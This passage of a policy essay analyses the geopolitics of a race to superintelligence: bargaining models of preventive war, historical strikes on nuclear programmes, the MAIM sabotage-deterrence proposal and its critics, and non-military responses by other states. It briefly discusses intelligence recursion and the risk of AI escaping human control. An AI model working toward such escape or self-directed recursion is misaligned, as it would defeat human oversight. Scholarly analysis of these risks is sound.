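Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the *bargaining surplus*. The surplus is what is left of the prize once each side has as much as it could get by fighting. In the ten-period example, if each side would lose 0.1 by going to war, each could get 4.9 by fighting today, which leaves a surplus of 0.2. By the next period the rising side could get 8.45 by force, a gain of 3.55, which is too large for any division of the surplus to offset.

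A slower shift in power is easier to settle peacefully. Powell also considers states that bargain indefinitely and care about the future almost as much as the present, where war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. They fight if the shift in the odds of winning in one period, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that survives, is greater than the fraction destroyed. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a jump of 45 percentage points in one period gives 0.405, which is above 0.1, so they fight. The same change spread over nine periods, at 5 points each, gives only 0.045 per period, and the rising side could keep the peace by making a concession in each one.

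Two contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster and more open race to advanced AI would be more stable. Sarah Kreps thinks it might be, because she sees the main danger in a long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives, when states may misread each other. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. Powell's rule supports Brundage's view, but it leaves out the misjudgements that worry Kreps, since everyone in Powell's examples knows the odds.

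### How much trust would be enough

The example has so far assumed that the holder takes whatever it can. Now suppose it might be restrained. The non-holder has half the prize today. A restrained holder would leave it with half in each of the other nine periods, worth 4.5 in total, while an unrestrained one would leave it with only the 0.35 it could get by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth either 5 or 0.85, and it beats attacking only if the non-holder is more than about 98 per cent confident of restraint. It needs to be that confident because waiting leaves it only 0.1 better off than attacking if the holder is restrained, but 4.05 worse off if the holder is not.

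When war costs more, the non-holder needs much less confidence in the holder's restraint to justify waiting. If war costs 2 instead of 0.1, attacking yields only 3. An unrestrained holder could then take everything after the first period, because resisting would no longer be worthwhile, but waiting is still better if the non-holder is at least about 56 per cent confident that the holder will show restraint. If war costs 4, the non-holder needs only about 11 per cent confidence. If war costs more than 4.5, it should wait even if it is certain to lose everything later.

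The government in an earlier example put the threat to its survival at one in eight, so it was 87.5 per cent confident of being left alone. With these payoffs, it should attack if war costs 0.1 and wait if war costs 2. The dividing line is a cost of about 0.56, roughly half of one period's prize. Raising the cost of an attack may therefore do as much for peace as making the holder more trustworthy.

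Several simplifications make attack look better here than it usually would be. In the example, war settles the matter for good, whereas a raid on data centres would probably only delay the programme. If the non-holder lost 2 in the raid and postponed the shift by two periods, it would keep its half for two more periods, a gain of only 1. The example also treats the shift as certain and has the non-holder value the tenth period as highly as the first. A leader who worries mainly about the next few years has less reason to fight now. Finally, the non-holder has an even chance of winning the war, which few countries would have against the United States. Brazil would not, so the calculation hardly applies to it.

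However, the example understates the pressure to attack by treating loss of the prize as the worst outcome, with a value of zero. A government that feared extermination would want much stronger assurance before it waited. The calculation also counts only the attacker's own losses, not the people its missiles would kill, so it can show that an attack would be prudent but not that it would be right.

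### When governments have attacked feared programmes

States have often had a motive for preventive attack but have seldom acted on it. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that even a limited shift in power can trigger an attack, most likely when the rising state crosses an important military threshold. His clearest example is the acquisition of nuclear weapons.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) tests statistically what made states more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons between 1941 and 2000. It includes plans that governments dropped, because there were too few actual strikes to learn much from them alone. States were more likely to attack or consider it when they had already fought the other country, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two had very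 different foreign policy interests.

If the same pattern held for AI, Washington would be more tempted to attack a Chinese programme than Beijing would be to attack an American one. Their past war in Korea and frequent conflicts of interest would tempt both governments, but only Washington would be facing a highly autocratic rival.

Governments can still hold back when all three conditions are present, as they were in the early 1960s, when China was building its first bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy sounded out Moscow about possible joint action, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb the next month. By 1969 the Soviet Union was considering an attack, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. China now had a small number of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet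 Union did not strike. By contrast, Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate when their facilities were struck.

A government may also attack a weapons programme that does not exist. Political Violence at a Glance describes work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that the largest and fastest shifts in power usually come from a state's own decision to arm. If rivals could see the weapons programme, they could often deter it by threatening war. The danger is greater when they cannot see clearly whether the state is arming. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

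These cases are an imperfect guide to AI. The countries that considered attacking mostly feared that a rival would become harder to coerce, not that it would rule the world, so they had a weaker motive than a state facing the sole holder of decisive AI would have. But most of their targets were weaker than the United States or China, and attacking either of those would be far more dangerous.

### Four variables in a race for AI

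In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine how these pressures might work in a race for artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They set aside whether anyone can build it and ask what would follow politically if rapid progress continued. The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables they use.

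The first variable Burdette and Demelash consider is the expected change in the balance of power, including how large, fast and lasting it would be. In the worked example, this is the fall from 50 to 5 per cent and the number of periods that follow. The second is how well each form of prevention would work, which the example leaves out by letting the winner keep everything. The third is the cost of prevention, and raising it from 0.1 to 2 lowered the necessary confidence from 98 to 56 per cent. The last is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because they expect a war or because they expect the rival to use its new strength to make excessive demands. This variable plays the same role as doubt about the holder's restraint.

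The four variables interact. A government that expects a huge shift in power may still hold back because sabotage would not work or because it thinks the future holder is friendly. This is why Canada is unlikely to bomb American data centres, even if it expects AI to be decisive. According to Import AI, the danger is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think change will be rapid and the first country to succeed will keep its lead.

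Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that preventive war was unlikely, though more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. These are judgements about hypothetical cases, since there has never been a war over AI. Even a low probability would matter a great deal if the war might become nuclear.

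The greatest risk of attack might come after a monopoly begins, when the holder could attack non-holders to stop them from catching up. Non-holders have more to fear, since a monopoly could end their independence, while a holder whose rival catches up loses its dominance but can probably still defend itself. But the holder would know that the technology worked, because it would have used it. It could also use its own AI to find the rival's facilities, disable them more easily and weaken any retaliation. A promise of restraint that ruled out conquest but allowed the holder to bomb foreign laboratories would therefore not reassure non-holders much.

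### Why the attack may never come

The United States and China, the leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. A data centre training a dangerous system may look much like one that handles bank records from the outside. In the worked example, a war that cost more than 4.5 was never worth starting, and a nuclear exchange could easily cost a country more than it hoped to save by attacking.

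Nuclear weapons also reduce the motive for attack. If China's arsenal would survive anything American AI could do, China could still resist an American monopoly and would have less reason to prevent one. China would lose that reassurance if its leaders came to believe that AI could find and destroy their missiles. The risk of American retaliation would still make an attack dangerous, but they would have much more to lose by waiting.

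An attack may also fail. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. The RAND paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also expresses doubt that intelligence about the other side's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

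The timing of a preventive attack is harder to justify against an AI program than against a nuclear one. A state either has a bomb or does not, and its first test usually reveals that it does. An AI system may improve a little every month, and a government that did not attack over last month's improvement will struggle to explain why this month's is intolerable. Espionage may also give a worried government a less drastic option than war.

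But uncertainty does not always restrain governments. Fearon describes how Japan and Russia misjudged their odds before their war of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed Japanese claims of strength, and explaining the war plan would have helped them defeat it. A government with a secret AI weapon would have the same difficulty proving its strength without helping its rivals counter the weapon. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces, so both sides could go to war expecting to win.

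Disbelief in superintelligence may be the strongest restraint on preventive attack for now, and Rendall and colleagues do not think that China yet appears bent on racing to build it. Import AI concludes from the RAND research that explaining powerful AI to policymakers might make them more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant would be a poor remedy, however. Rendall and colleagues note that complacency about superintelligence could also lead states to underestimate the risk of AI escaping human control, and leaders who had never thought about the technology would have to form their first opinion of it during a crisis.

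### What could turn fear into an attack

Plain evidence would convince skeptical states. Rendall and colleagues think states might be especially willing to risk nuclear war if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an *intelligence explosion*, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one at increasing speed. They cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

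The Cuban missile crisis partly supports the argument that fear can lead to preventive attack. President Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites, and he accepted a real danger of nuclear war to get the missiles removed. But he chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and he settled the crisis partly by secretly agreeing to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. A government can be willing to risk a war and still prefer a bargain. The bargain in Cuba was easy to check because the missiles could be photographed from the air as they left, but photographs could not confirm the removal of an AI capability.

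A sudden lead is more dangerous than a gradual one because it leaves no time for a series of concessions. It could also combine the preventive motive with a preemptive one. Fearon compares the preemptive case to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. States face the same problem when the advantage of striking first is greater than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Suppose a country wins 70 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 30 per cent if it is attacked. If the prize is worth 1 and each side's losses from fighting are worth 0.1, striking first is worth 0.4, which is more than the combined losses of 0.2, and no division of the prize will make both sides prefer peace.

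AI could create a first-strike advantage, or the belief in one, if it enabled a cyberattack that paralysed the enemy's forces before they could respond. Brundage warns that a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues argue that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis, and automated warfare would give leaders less time to discover their mistake.

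How long the non-holder expects the lead to last matters just as much. In the earlier example, the non-holder has half the prize and faces a war that would reduce its payoff by 2. If it expects an abusive holder to take everything from the second period onwards, waiting yields 0.5 and attacking yields 3. If it expects to catch up after two bad periods and recover its half, waiting yields 4, so it should wait. Anyone who publicly claims that the winner of the race will dominate forever therefore risks being attacked. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind an American race for superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, the United States has a reason to hurry, but its rivals also have a reason to stop it by force.

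Simulations give some support to the idea that these beliefs encourage aggression. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) describes a game in which teams play governments and other actors in the AI race. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants discussed an AI crisis with a simulated US national security adviser. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China mathematically and finds that adding the option of a preemptive strike makes the contest less stable. None of this shows how often real governments would attack, because players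 who start a war in a game don't suffer its consequences.

A preventive war over AI might look like a war over something else. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. Levy notes that governments with a preventive motive sometimes provoke the other side into moving first, to shift the blame. In 1914 German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. A government that feared its rival's AI could likewise let a dispute over Taiwan escalate into war, then destroy or cut off the chip supply and claim the war was about the island.

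## Threatening sabotage to prevent a monopoly

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want the danger of preventive attack to give states a reason for restraint. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they argued that a state racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals because it may be able to dominate them if it controls the finished system, and may endanger everyone, including itself, if it loses control. China would therefore have a reason to fear an American project even if it completely trusted American intentions.

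China could also act against the project before it was finished. Training the most advanced AI takes large, expensive data centres that foreign governments can find and disrupt. If Washington and Beijing each expect the other to sabotage a rush to build superintelligence, neither has much to gain from trying, and both may prefer to advance slowly. Hendrycks and his co-authors named this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage could range from covert interference and cyberattacks to open military attacks on AI facilities and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. A government would start with the mildest methods and turn to harsher ones only if its rival carried on, a sequence known as an *escalation ladder*.

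They most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja, who answered the critics in September 2025, think a recursion is the most likely way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one. It is also a likely way to lose control. They call sabotage at this point preemption, though most of it would be preventive action.

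### A forecast and a recommendation

In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that MAIM will become the default regime once governments recognise the possibility. They also advise governments to make the balance less dangerous by telling rivals which projects they would treat as a threat, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

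In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the paper blurred its forecast with its advice. A defender of the paper, replying below the essay, agreed that it could have been clearer. The defender forecasts that governments can already observe and cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of chips, and have reason to do so when a rival pulls far ahead. The advice is to keep projects vulnerable even if new techniques would let them shrink, spread out or hide. Even if the forecast is right, the advice could be wrong, because the United States might do better to defend its data centres than to leave them exposed.

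Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the forecast into three premises ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence):

1. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.
2. Expecting that, it would sabotage the American programme.
3. Washington would then give way, because the alternative might be a world war.

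Delaney puts the first premise at about 70 per cent and each of the other two at about 60 per cent if the ones before it are true, which makes roughly 25 per cent for all three. These are one researcher's estimates, and the total depends on how he defines the second premise, which he counts as true only if sabotage delays the American programme by at least six months. The first two premises therefore imply a 42 per cent chance of such a delay, whether or not Washington gives way. But if the threat were so convincing that Washington never tried for a monopoly, there would be no sabotage, and the second premise would be false even though deterrence had worked. So 25 per cent is only a rough guide to the chance that MAIM would deter anyone.

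### Would China expect to be disempowered?

China's position depends on how far behind it is. Wildeford and Delaney noted in 2025 that it was only about six months behind the United States and that AI had been improving at a manageable pace. They also thought China could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Theft might not close the gap, because China has fewer chips to run a stolen model on.

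Chinese leaders would also have to believe all this. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to it as American ones, and point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. But preparing an attack is much easier than persuading a head of government to order one. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, so far, neither government seems to be thinking as MAIM predicts. According to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI throughout the economy matters as much as having the best model, and they see no moment of strategic defeat approaching. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that systems like today's chatbots will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters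 are wrong, China may not issue a threat until it is too late.

Mazarr thinks the Chinese view is roughly correct. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and to arrive in some fields well before others, so that neither country ever gets a comprehensive advantage. Discoveries would still need testing, and manufacturing would still take time. If he is right, the first premise is false, and the danger MAIM is meant to prevent will not arise.

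American officials have given China some reason to think otherwise. An executive order of November 2025 compared the American AI effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. A Chinese official who doubts that superintelligence is possible can still conclude that Washington is trying to build it. Even so, Delaney's 70 per cent looks high for the Chinese government as Mazarr describes it, partly because Delaney expects China to become much more aware of the stakes in the coming years.

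### Would China carry out the threat?

If Chinese leaders did expect to lose everything, they could not rely on American promises, which would be hard to enforce against a dominant United States. They would have a strong motive for sabotage, but they would first have to notice that the United States was close to a decisive lead. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much and are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than the leading American ones, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A breakthrough might also happen faster than anyone could detect it. Spies would have to watch at least a dozen American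 laboratories working on advanced AI, some of them at several sites, and both governments have reason to hide or understate their progress.

Arnold fears that China might miss a real bid for dominance, or might mistake a harmless project for one and start a war. In his example of the second error, a government sees its rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and thinks the rival is racing for superintelligence.

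False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that the United States is attempting a recursion, and that Chinese intelligence would detect 90 per cent of real attempts but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without an attempt. The chance of an alarm in any year is then 14 per cent, with 4.5 per cent from real attempts and 9.5 per cent from mistakes, so about two alarms in three would be false. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to 1 per cent, more than four in five alarms would be real.

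Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that China would be afraid in either case. But a government that has promised and prepared to sabotage threatening projects is more likely to turn a false alarm into an attack. Their proposal must reduce false alarms by more than it raises the chance of acting on one, and whether it does depends almost entirely on the inspections.

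China would also have to tell the United States what it must not do. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the *red line*, the act that will provoke a response. Nobody should be able to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, the other side must be able to detect a crossing, and both sides must know where the line is. He thinks fully automated AI research fails as a red line because it leaves almost no time to react. Developers could also approach it in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

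Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because a government knows when its power grid has failed, even if it is unsure who did it, while a recursion might look from outside like any other heavy use of a data centre.

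Inspections would help, and the paper suggests that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state that cannot see whether its rival has crossed the line cannot convincingly threaten to respond when it does. The state could instead threaten other assets until the rival admits inspectors, which he compares to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to start with vague red lines and clarify them through regular talks. If talks failed, a state would use mild sabotage to show its rival that it had gone too far. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Foreign governments could detect these activities more easily, but the earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI for everyone.

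Even if China were sure of its facts, it might be too afraid to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. An open strike would be riskier still, because the United States might not be able to tell whether an approaching long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead. Governments also regard training AI as a normal business activity and bombing a company's data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd to many people in 1930. But it took Hiroshima and a Soviet bomb to make that idea familiar, and governments may not get such a clear warning about AI.

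A threat can work even if nobody would deliberately carry out its worst part. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (September 2026), Kluth recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can convincingly threaten to light a match, but either can make a fire more likely. Similarly, China could hardly threaten nuclear war over a training run, but it could begin a campaign of sabotage that both sides knew might escalate beyond their control.

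Covert cyber sabotage is therefore much more likely than a missile strike, but it is also the kind of sabotage least certain to cause the six-month delay described in Delaney's second premise.

### Would sabotage work, and would Washington give way?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined government, which could rebuild its data centres, move the work elsewhere or put it underground. Abecassis expects delays at best, because developers who lost their latest progress could go back to an earlier version of the model. He notes that even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises on the AI race, he has seen players representing the United States and China sabotage each other repeatedly, but has not yet seen them halt AI development.

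Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. They say that today's large data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax, and that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A country could correct these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it in the race.

Sabotage that only sometimes works may not deter anyone. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 to the country that completed it. If sabotage stops the project seven times in ten, the expected return is still 30, so the country goes ahead. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to make the project a bad investment. Strategists call the threat to make a project fail *deterrence by denial*. With *deterrence by punishment*, the other side also threatens unrelated harm. In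 this example, a guaranteed penalty of more than 20 would be enough even if sabotage failed three times in ten. But punishment means attacking things other than AI projects, and Abecassis thinks this would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely. He concedes that cautious leaders might refuse a gamble even when the expected return exceeded the cost.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a related difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published soon after the paper. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they observe that a country that stops its programme to avoid sabotage loses it just as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

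Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a country that insisted on racing. The country would have to spend money on defences, and might avoid a recursion if rivals threatened to respond most harshly to that. If it protected its data centres, refused to negotiate and ignored milder sabotage, its rivals would have ample evidence of its hostile intentions. The last inference is too quick, because some writers recommend that peaceful states protect their AI industries too. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), for example, presents resilience as a way to deter conflict. A country that followed this advice would look aggressive to one that followed Hendrycks and Khoja's.

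Mazarr and his colleagues thought MAIM might make war more likely. Each side would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, without knowing when the critical moment had arrived, and the result might be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would also have a reason to hurry, since the first to reach superintelligence could prevent the other's attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race would bring. Countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its models. This supports their claim that doing nothing is dangerous, but it does not show that a standing threat of sabotage is safer than other ways of reducing the danger, which is what Mazarr disputes.

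Washington might still give way. Delaney argues that Americans care little about dominating the world and a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. If China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI, and an American president could present a joint slowdown as a safety measure. But a president might think China was bluffing, or fear looking weak. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which Washington hardens its data centres, conceals its progress and threatens massive retaliation for any sabotage.

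Recent American politics suggests that a concession would be hard. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on his own industry to slow down. Common Dreams reports that Trump responded by denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that only China could welcome. If his administration reacts this way to a request from American executives, it would struggle to slow down under a threat from Beijing. But public statements don't reliably predict what a government would do in a nuclear crisis, as the secret part of Kennedy's bargain over Cuba shows.

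### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and his co-authors modelled their term on *mutual assured destruction*, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return. The two situations differ in several ways.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To devastate the attacker's country | To delay or wreck an AI project, with wider attacks in reserve |
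| When it would act | After an attack begins | Before the project is complete |
| How visible the trigger is | A missile attack is hard to miss | A dangerous project may look like an ordinary one |
| If the threat does not deter | Nuclear war, probably with no second chance | The state can try sabotage again until its rival finishes |

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics make too much of the comparison with mutual assured destruction. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so a state need not keep weapons that could survive a first strike. The victim also does not need to know who attacked it, because a project that somebody will probably sabotage is a bad investment no matter who does it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

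According to Mazarr, MAIM turns the logic of the Cold War upside down. Peace then rested on the fact that neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes readiness to strike first a permanent policy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the older logic in a formula. A nuclear power should strike first only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

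where I is the cost of making the attempt, p is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. If I is 10, D is 1,000 and p is 90 per cent, the prize must be worth more than about 122. If p falls to 50 per cent, it must be worth more than 1,020. In other words, a secure arsenal protects its owner by making an attack on it unprofitable. In the paper's model of the AI race, the country that comes second has no such protection. The winner dominates it completely or, if the winner loses control of its AI, both are ruined.

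That conclusion depends on the assumption of total dominance, which Mazarr rejects. It also matters who attacks whom. China might be unable to retaliate after losing the race, but if it bombed American data centres beforehand, it would face the nuclear arsenal the United States already has. Nuclear deterrence would therefore discourage the attacks on which the new deterrent relies.

The last row of the table shows a real advantage of sabotage. Nuclear deterrence has to work every time, while a failed cyberattack leaves both sides alive and able to bargain. But the victim learns from each attempt how to defend itself, and the risk of war accumulates. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of starting a war, ten attempts would have about a 40 per cent chance of starting one. Delaying the victim by a month or two might not be worth that risk.

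### Should governments keep AI projects vulnerable?

Even if all three premises are true, governments might be wise to discourage MAIM. Delaney compares futures in which sabotage leads to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States wins the race. Someone who thinks developers need many more years to make superintelligence safe has a strong reason to prefer the slowdown and may accept some risk of war to get it. Others may prefer an American victory because they expect safety to be manageable or dread sharing the future with the Chinese Communist Party.

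People who disagree about this will also disagree about how secure AI projects should be. MAIM works best if foreign governments can observe and disrupt these projects, so its supporters have a reason not to protect data centres too well. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can enter may not keep out skilled criminals. Inspections and remote sites would reduce this conflict, since neither requires leaving models easy to steal.

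AI projects may also stop being vulnerable to sabotage, whatever governments want. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing and like that it would slow both sides down, but they warn that better AI-assisted monitoring might make covert sabotage infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, a rival could threaten only missile strikes, which they regard as dangerously unstable. MAIM would then depend on its least believable threat just as the technology was becoming most powerful.

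Hendrycks and Khoja accept that mutual threats of sabotage may be a temporary arrangement. In their 2025 reply, they hope the threats will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. They think states are unlikely to build such a system without a strong reason, and that the threats would provide one.

### Whose judgement everyone would depend on

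Under MAIM, China could disable an American project that worried it, so it would not need to trust the United States with a decisive technology. But each country would have to trust the other to recognise a dangerous project, leave harmless ones alone and stop before sabotage turned into war.

A saboteur's motives would be as hard to judge as a lone holder's. Sabotage that delayed an American company by a year would help its Chinese competitors even if the American project had been harmless. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counts stealing a model as arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries, but it would also give the thief a better model. Arnold notes that there is only a small difference between spying to monitor a rival's progress and stealing secrets to get there first. The United States might be unable to tell whether China was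 acting out of fear or opportunism. China could show that it was afraid by accepting the same limits and inspections it demanded of the United States, which an opportunist would be reluctant to do.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that anonymous sabotage can deter, but nobody can hold an unknown attacker to account for a mistake. If Russia disabled an American data centre and left no trace, the United States might blame China and retaliate.

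In 2023, before MAIM was proposed, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. Its members would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. This plan would have relied less on any one government, because the members would have agreed beforehand on what was forbidden. Under the simplest form of MAIM, a rival decides for itself what it will not tolerate, and may do so in the middle of a crisis.

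The two sides might not stay equally vulnerable either. A country with much better AI could probably defend its data centres and disrupt its rival's, so the threat of sabotage would deter the leader less as its lead grew. If the leader escaped sabotage altogether, it would gain the monopoly that MAIM was supposed to prevent.

Brazil could not credibly threaten either side. It might well prefer two great powers that restrained each other to one that dominated everybody, but it would have no say in what either power regarded as a threat.

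## Responses without force

Brazil cannot sabotage an American data centre and could not survive a war over one, Canada would not want to attack its ally, and China might decide that an attack was too dangerous. These and other non-holders can still respond without force to a lone holder, or to a country about to become one, in six main ways.

| Response | What it requires | How fast it could work | How it can fail |
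|---|---|---|---|
| Match the technology | Chips, engineers and electricity, or a successful theft | Years to build, perhaps weeks to steal | The leader stays ahead, or attacks first |
| Form a coalition | Governments that will share costs and follow a common plan | Months for a joint protest, years for joint forces | Members wait for others to pay, or the holder buys one off |
| Withhold inputs | Control of something the holder cannot soon replace | Weeks to years | The holder uses stockpiles, finds substitutes or retaliates |
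| Bargain for access or inspection | Something the holder wants | Months to years | The holder cuts off access or hides what matters |
| Become harder to coerce | Secure networks, reserves and, for a few countries, weapons that can survive an attack | Months for some measures, years for most | The holder finds a way round the defences |
| Accept the lead | Willingness to depend on the holder | At once | The holder, or its next government, abuses its power |

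The timings are rough guesses, because AI could speed up both a rival's work and the holder's countermeasures.

Few countries besides the great powers could afford to match the leader. Those that did would have their own deterrent if catching up late was good enough, as it was for the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. Stealing the technology would be quicker than developing it. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals can keep up by stealing the leader's research if its security is poor, but that excellent security gives them more reason to attack because it removes their easiest way of catching up.

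Some smaller countries could withhold inputs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could slow the growth of chip production by blocking exports of those machines. But the chips already in American data centres would keep working, and Washington could retaliate by withholding the American parts that ASML needs. China could act faster with rare earths, the metals used in many magnets and electronic devices, because it refines most of the world's supply. When it restricted exports of several of them in 2025, some foreign car factories soon ran short. This leverage is greatest before the new technology works, since the holder's AI might later design substitutes.

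A government could use such leverage to bargain for access to the technology or the right to inspect it. The holder could easily grant access through the internet, but could cut it off just as easily. A copy of the system running on Brazilian chips would be harder to take back, although Brazil would still depend on the holder for the next version. Inspectors could warn of danger but could not stop a holder who decided to expel them.

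Accepting the lead requires little sacrifice at first and may be sensible if the lead will be short, but that is hard to know. In the RAND exercises described by Predd and colleagues, participants playing out a Chinese breakthrough wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether the breakthrough gave China a lasting advantage. Brazil would need the same information and would find it much harder to get.

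### Why nobody formed a coalition against the United States after 1991

Whether other states unite against a lone holder may depend on how threatening they find it. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that states tend to check any dangerous concentration of power by building up their own forces or forming alliances. Stephen Walt amended this in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), which proposed the *balance-of-threat theory* that states oppose the most threatening state, even if it isn't the strongest. In this theory, a state is more threatening if it is powerful, close by, well equipped to attack and apparently aggressive. During the Cold War, Western European countries allied with the United States, which was richer than the Soviet Union but further away and, to them, seemed less likely to invade.

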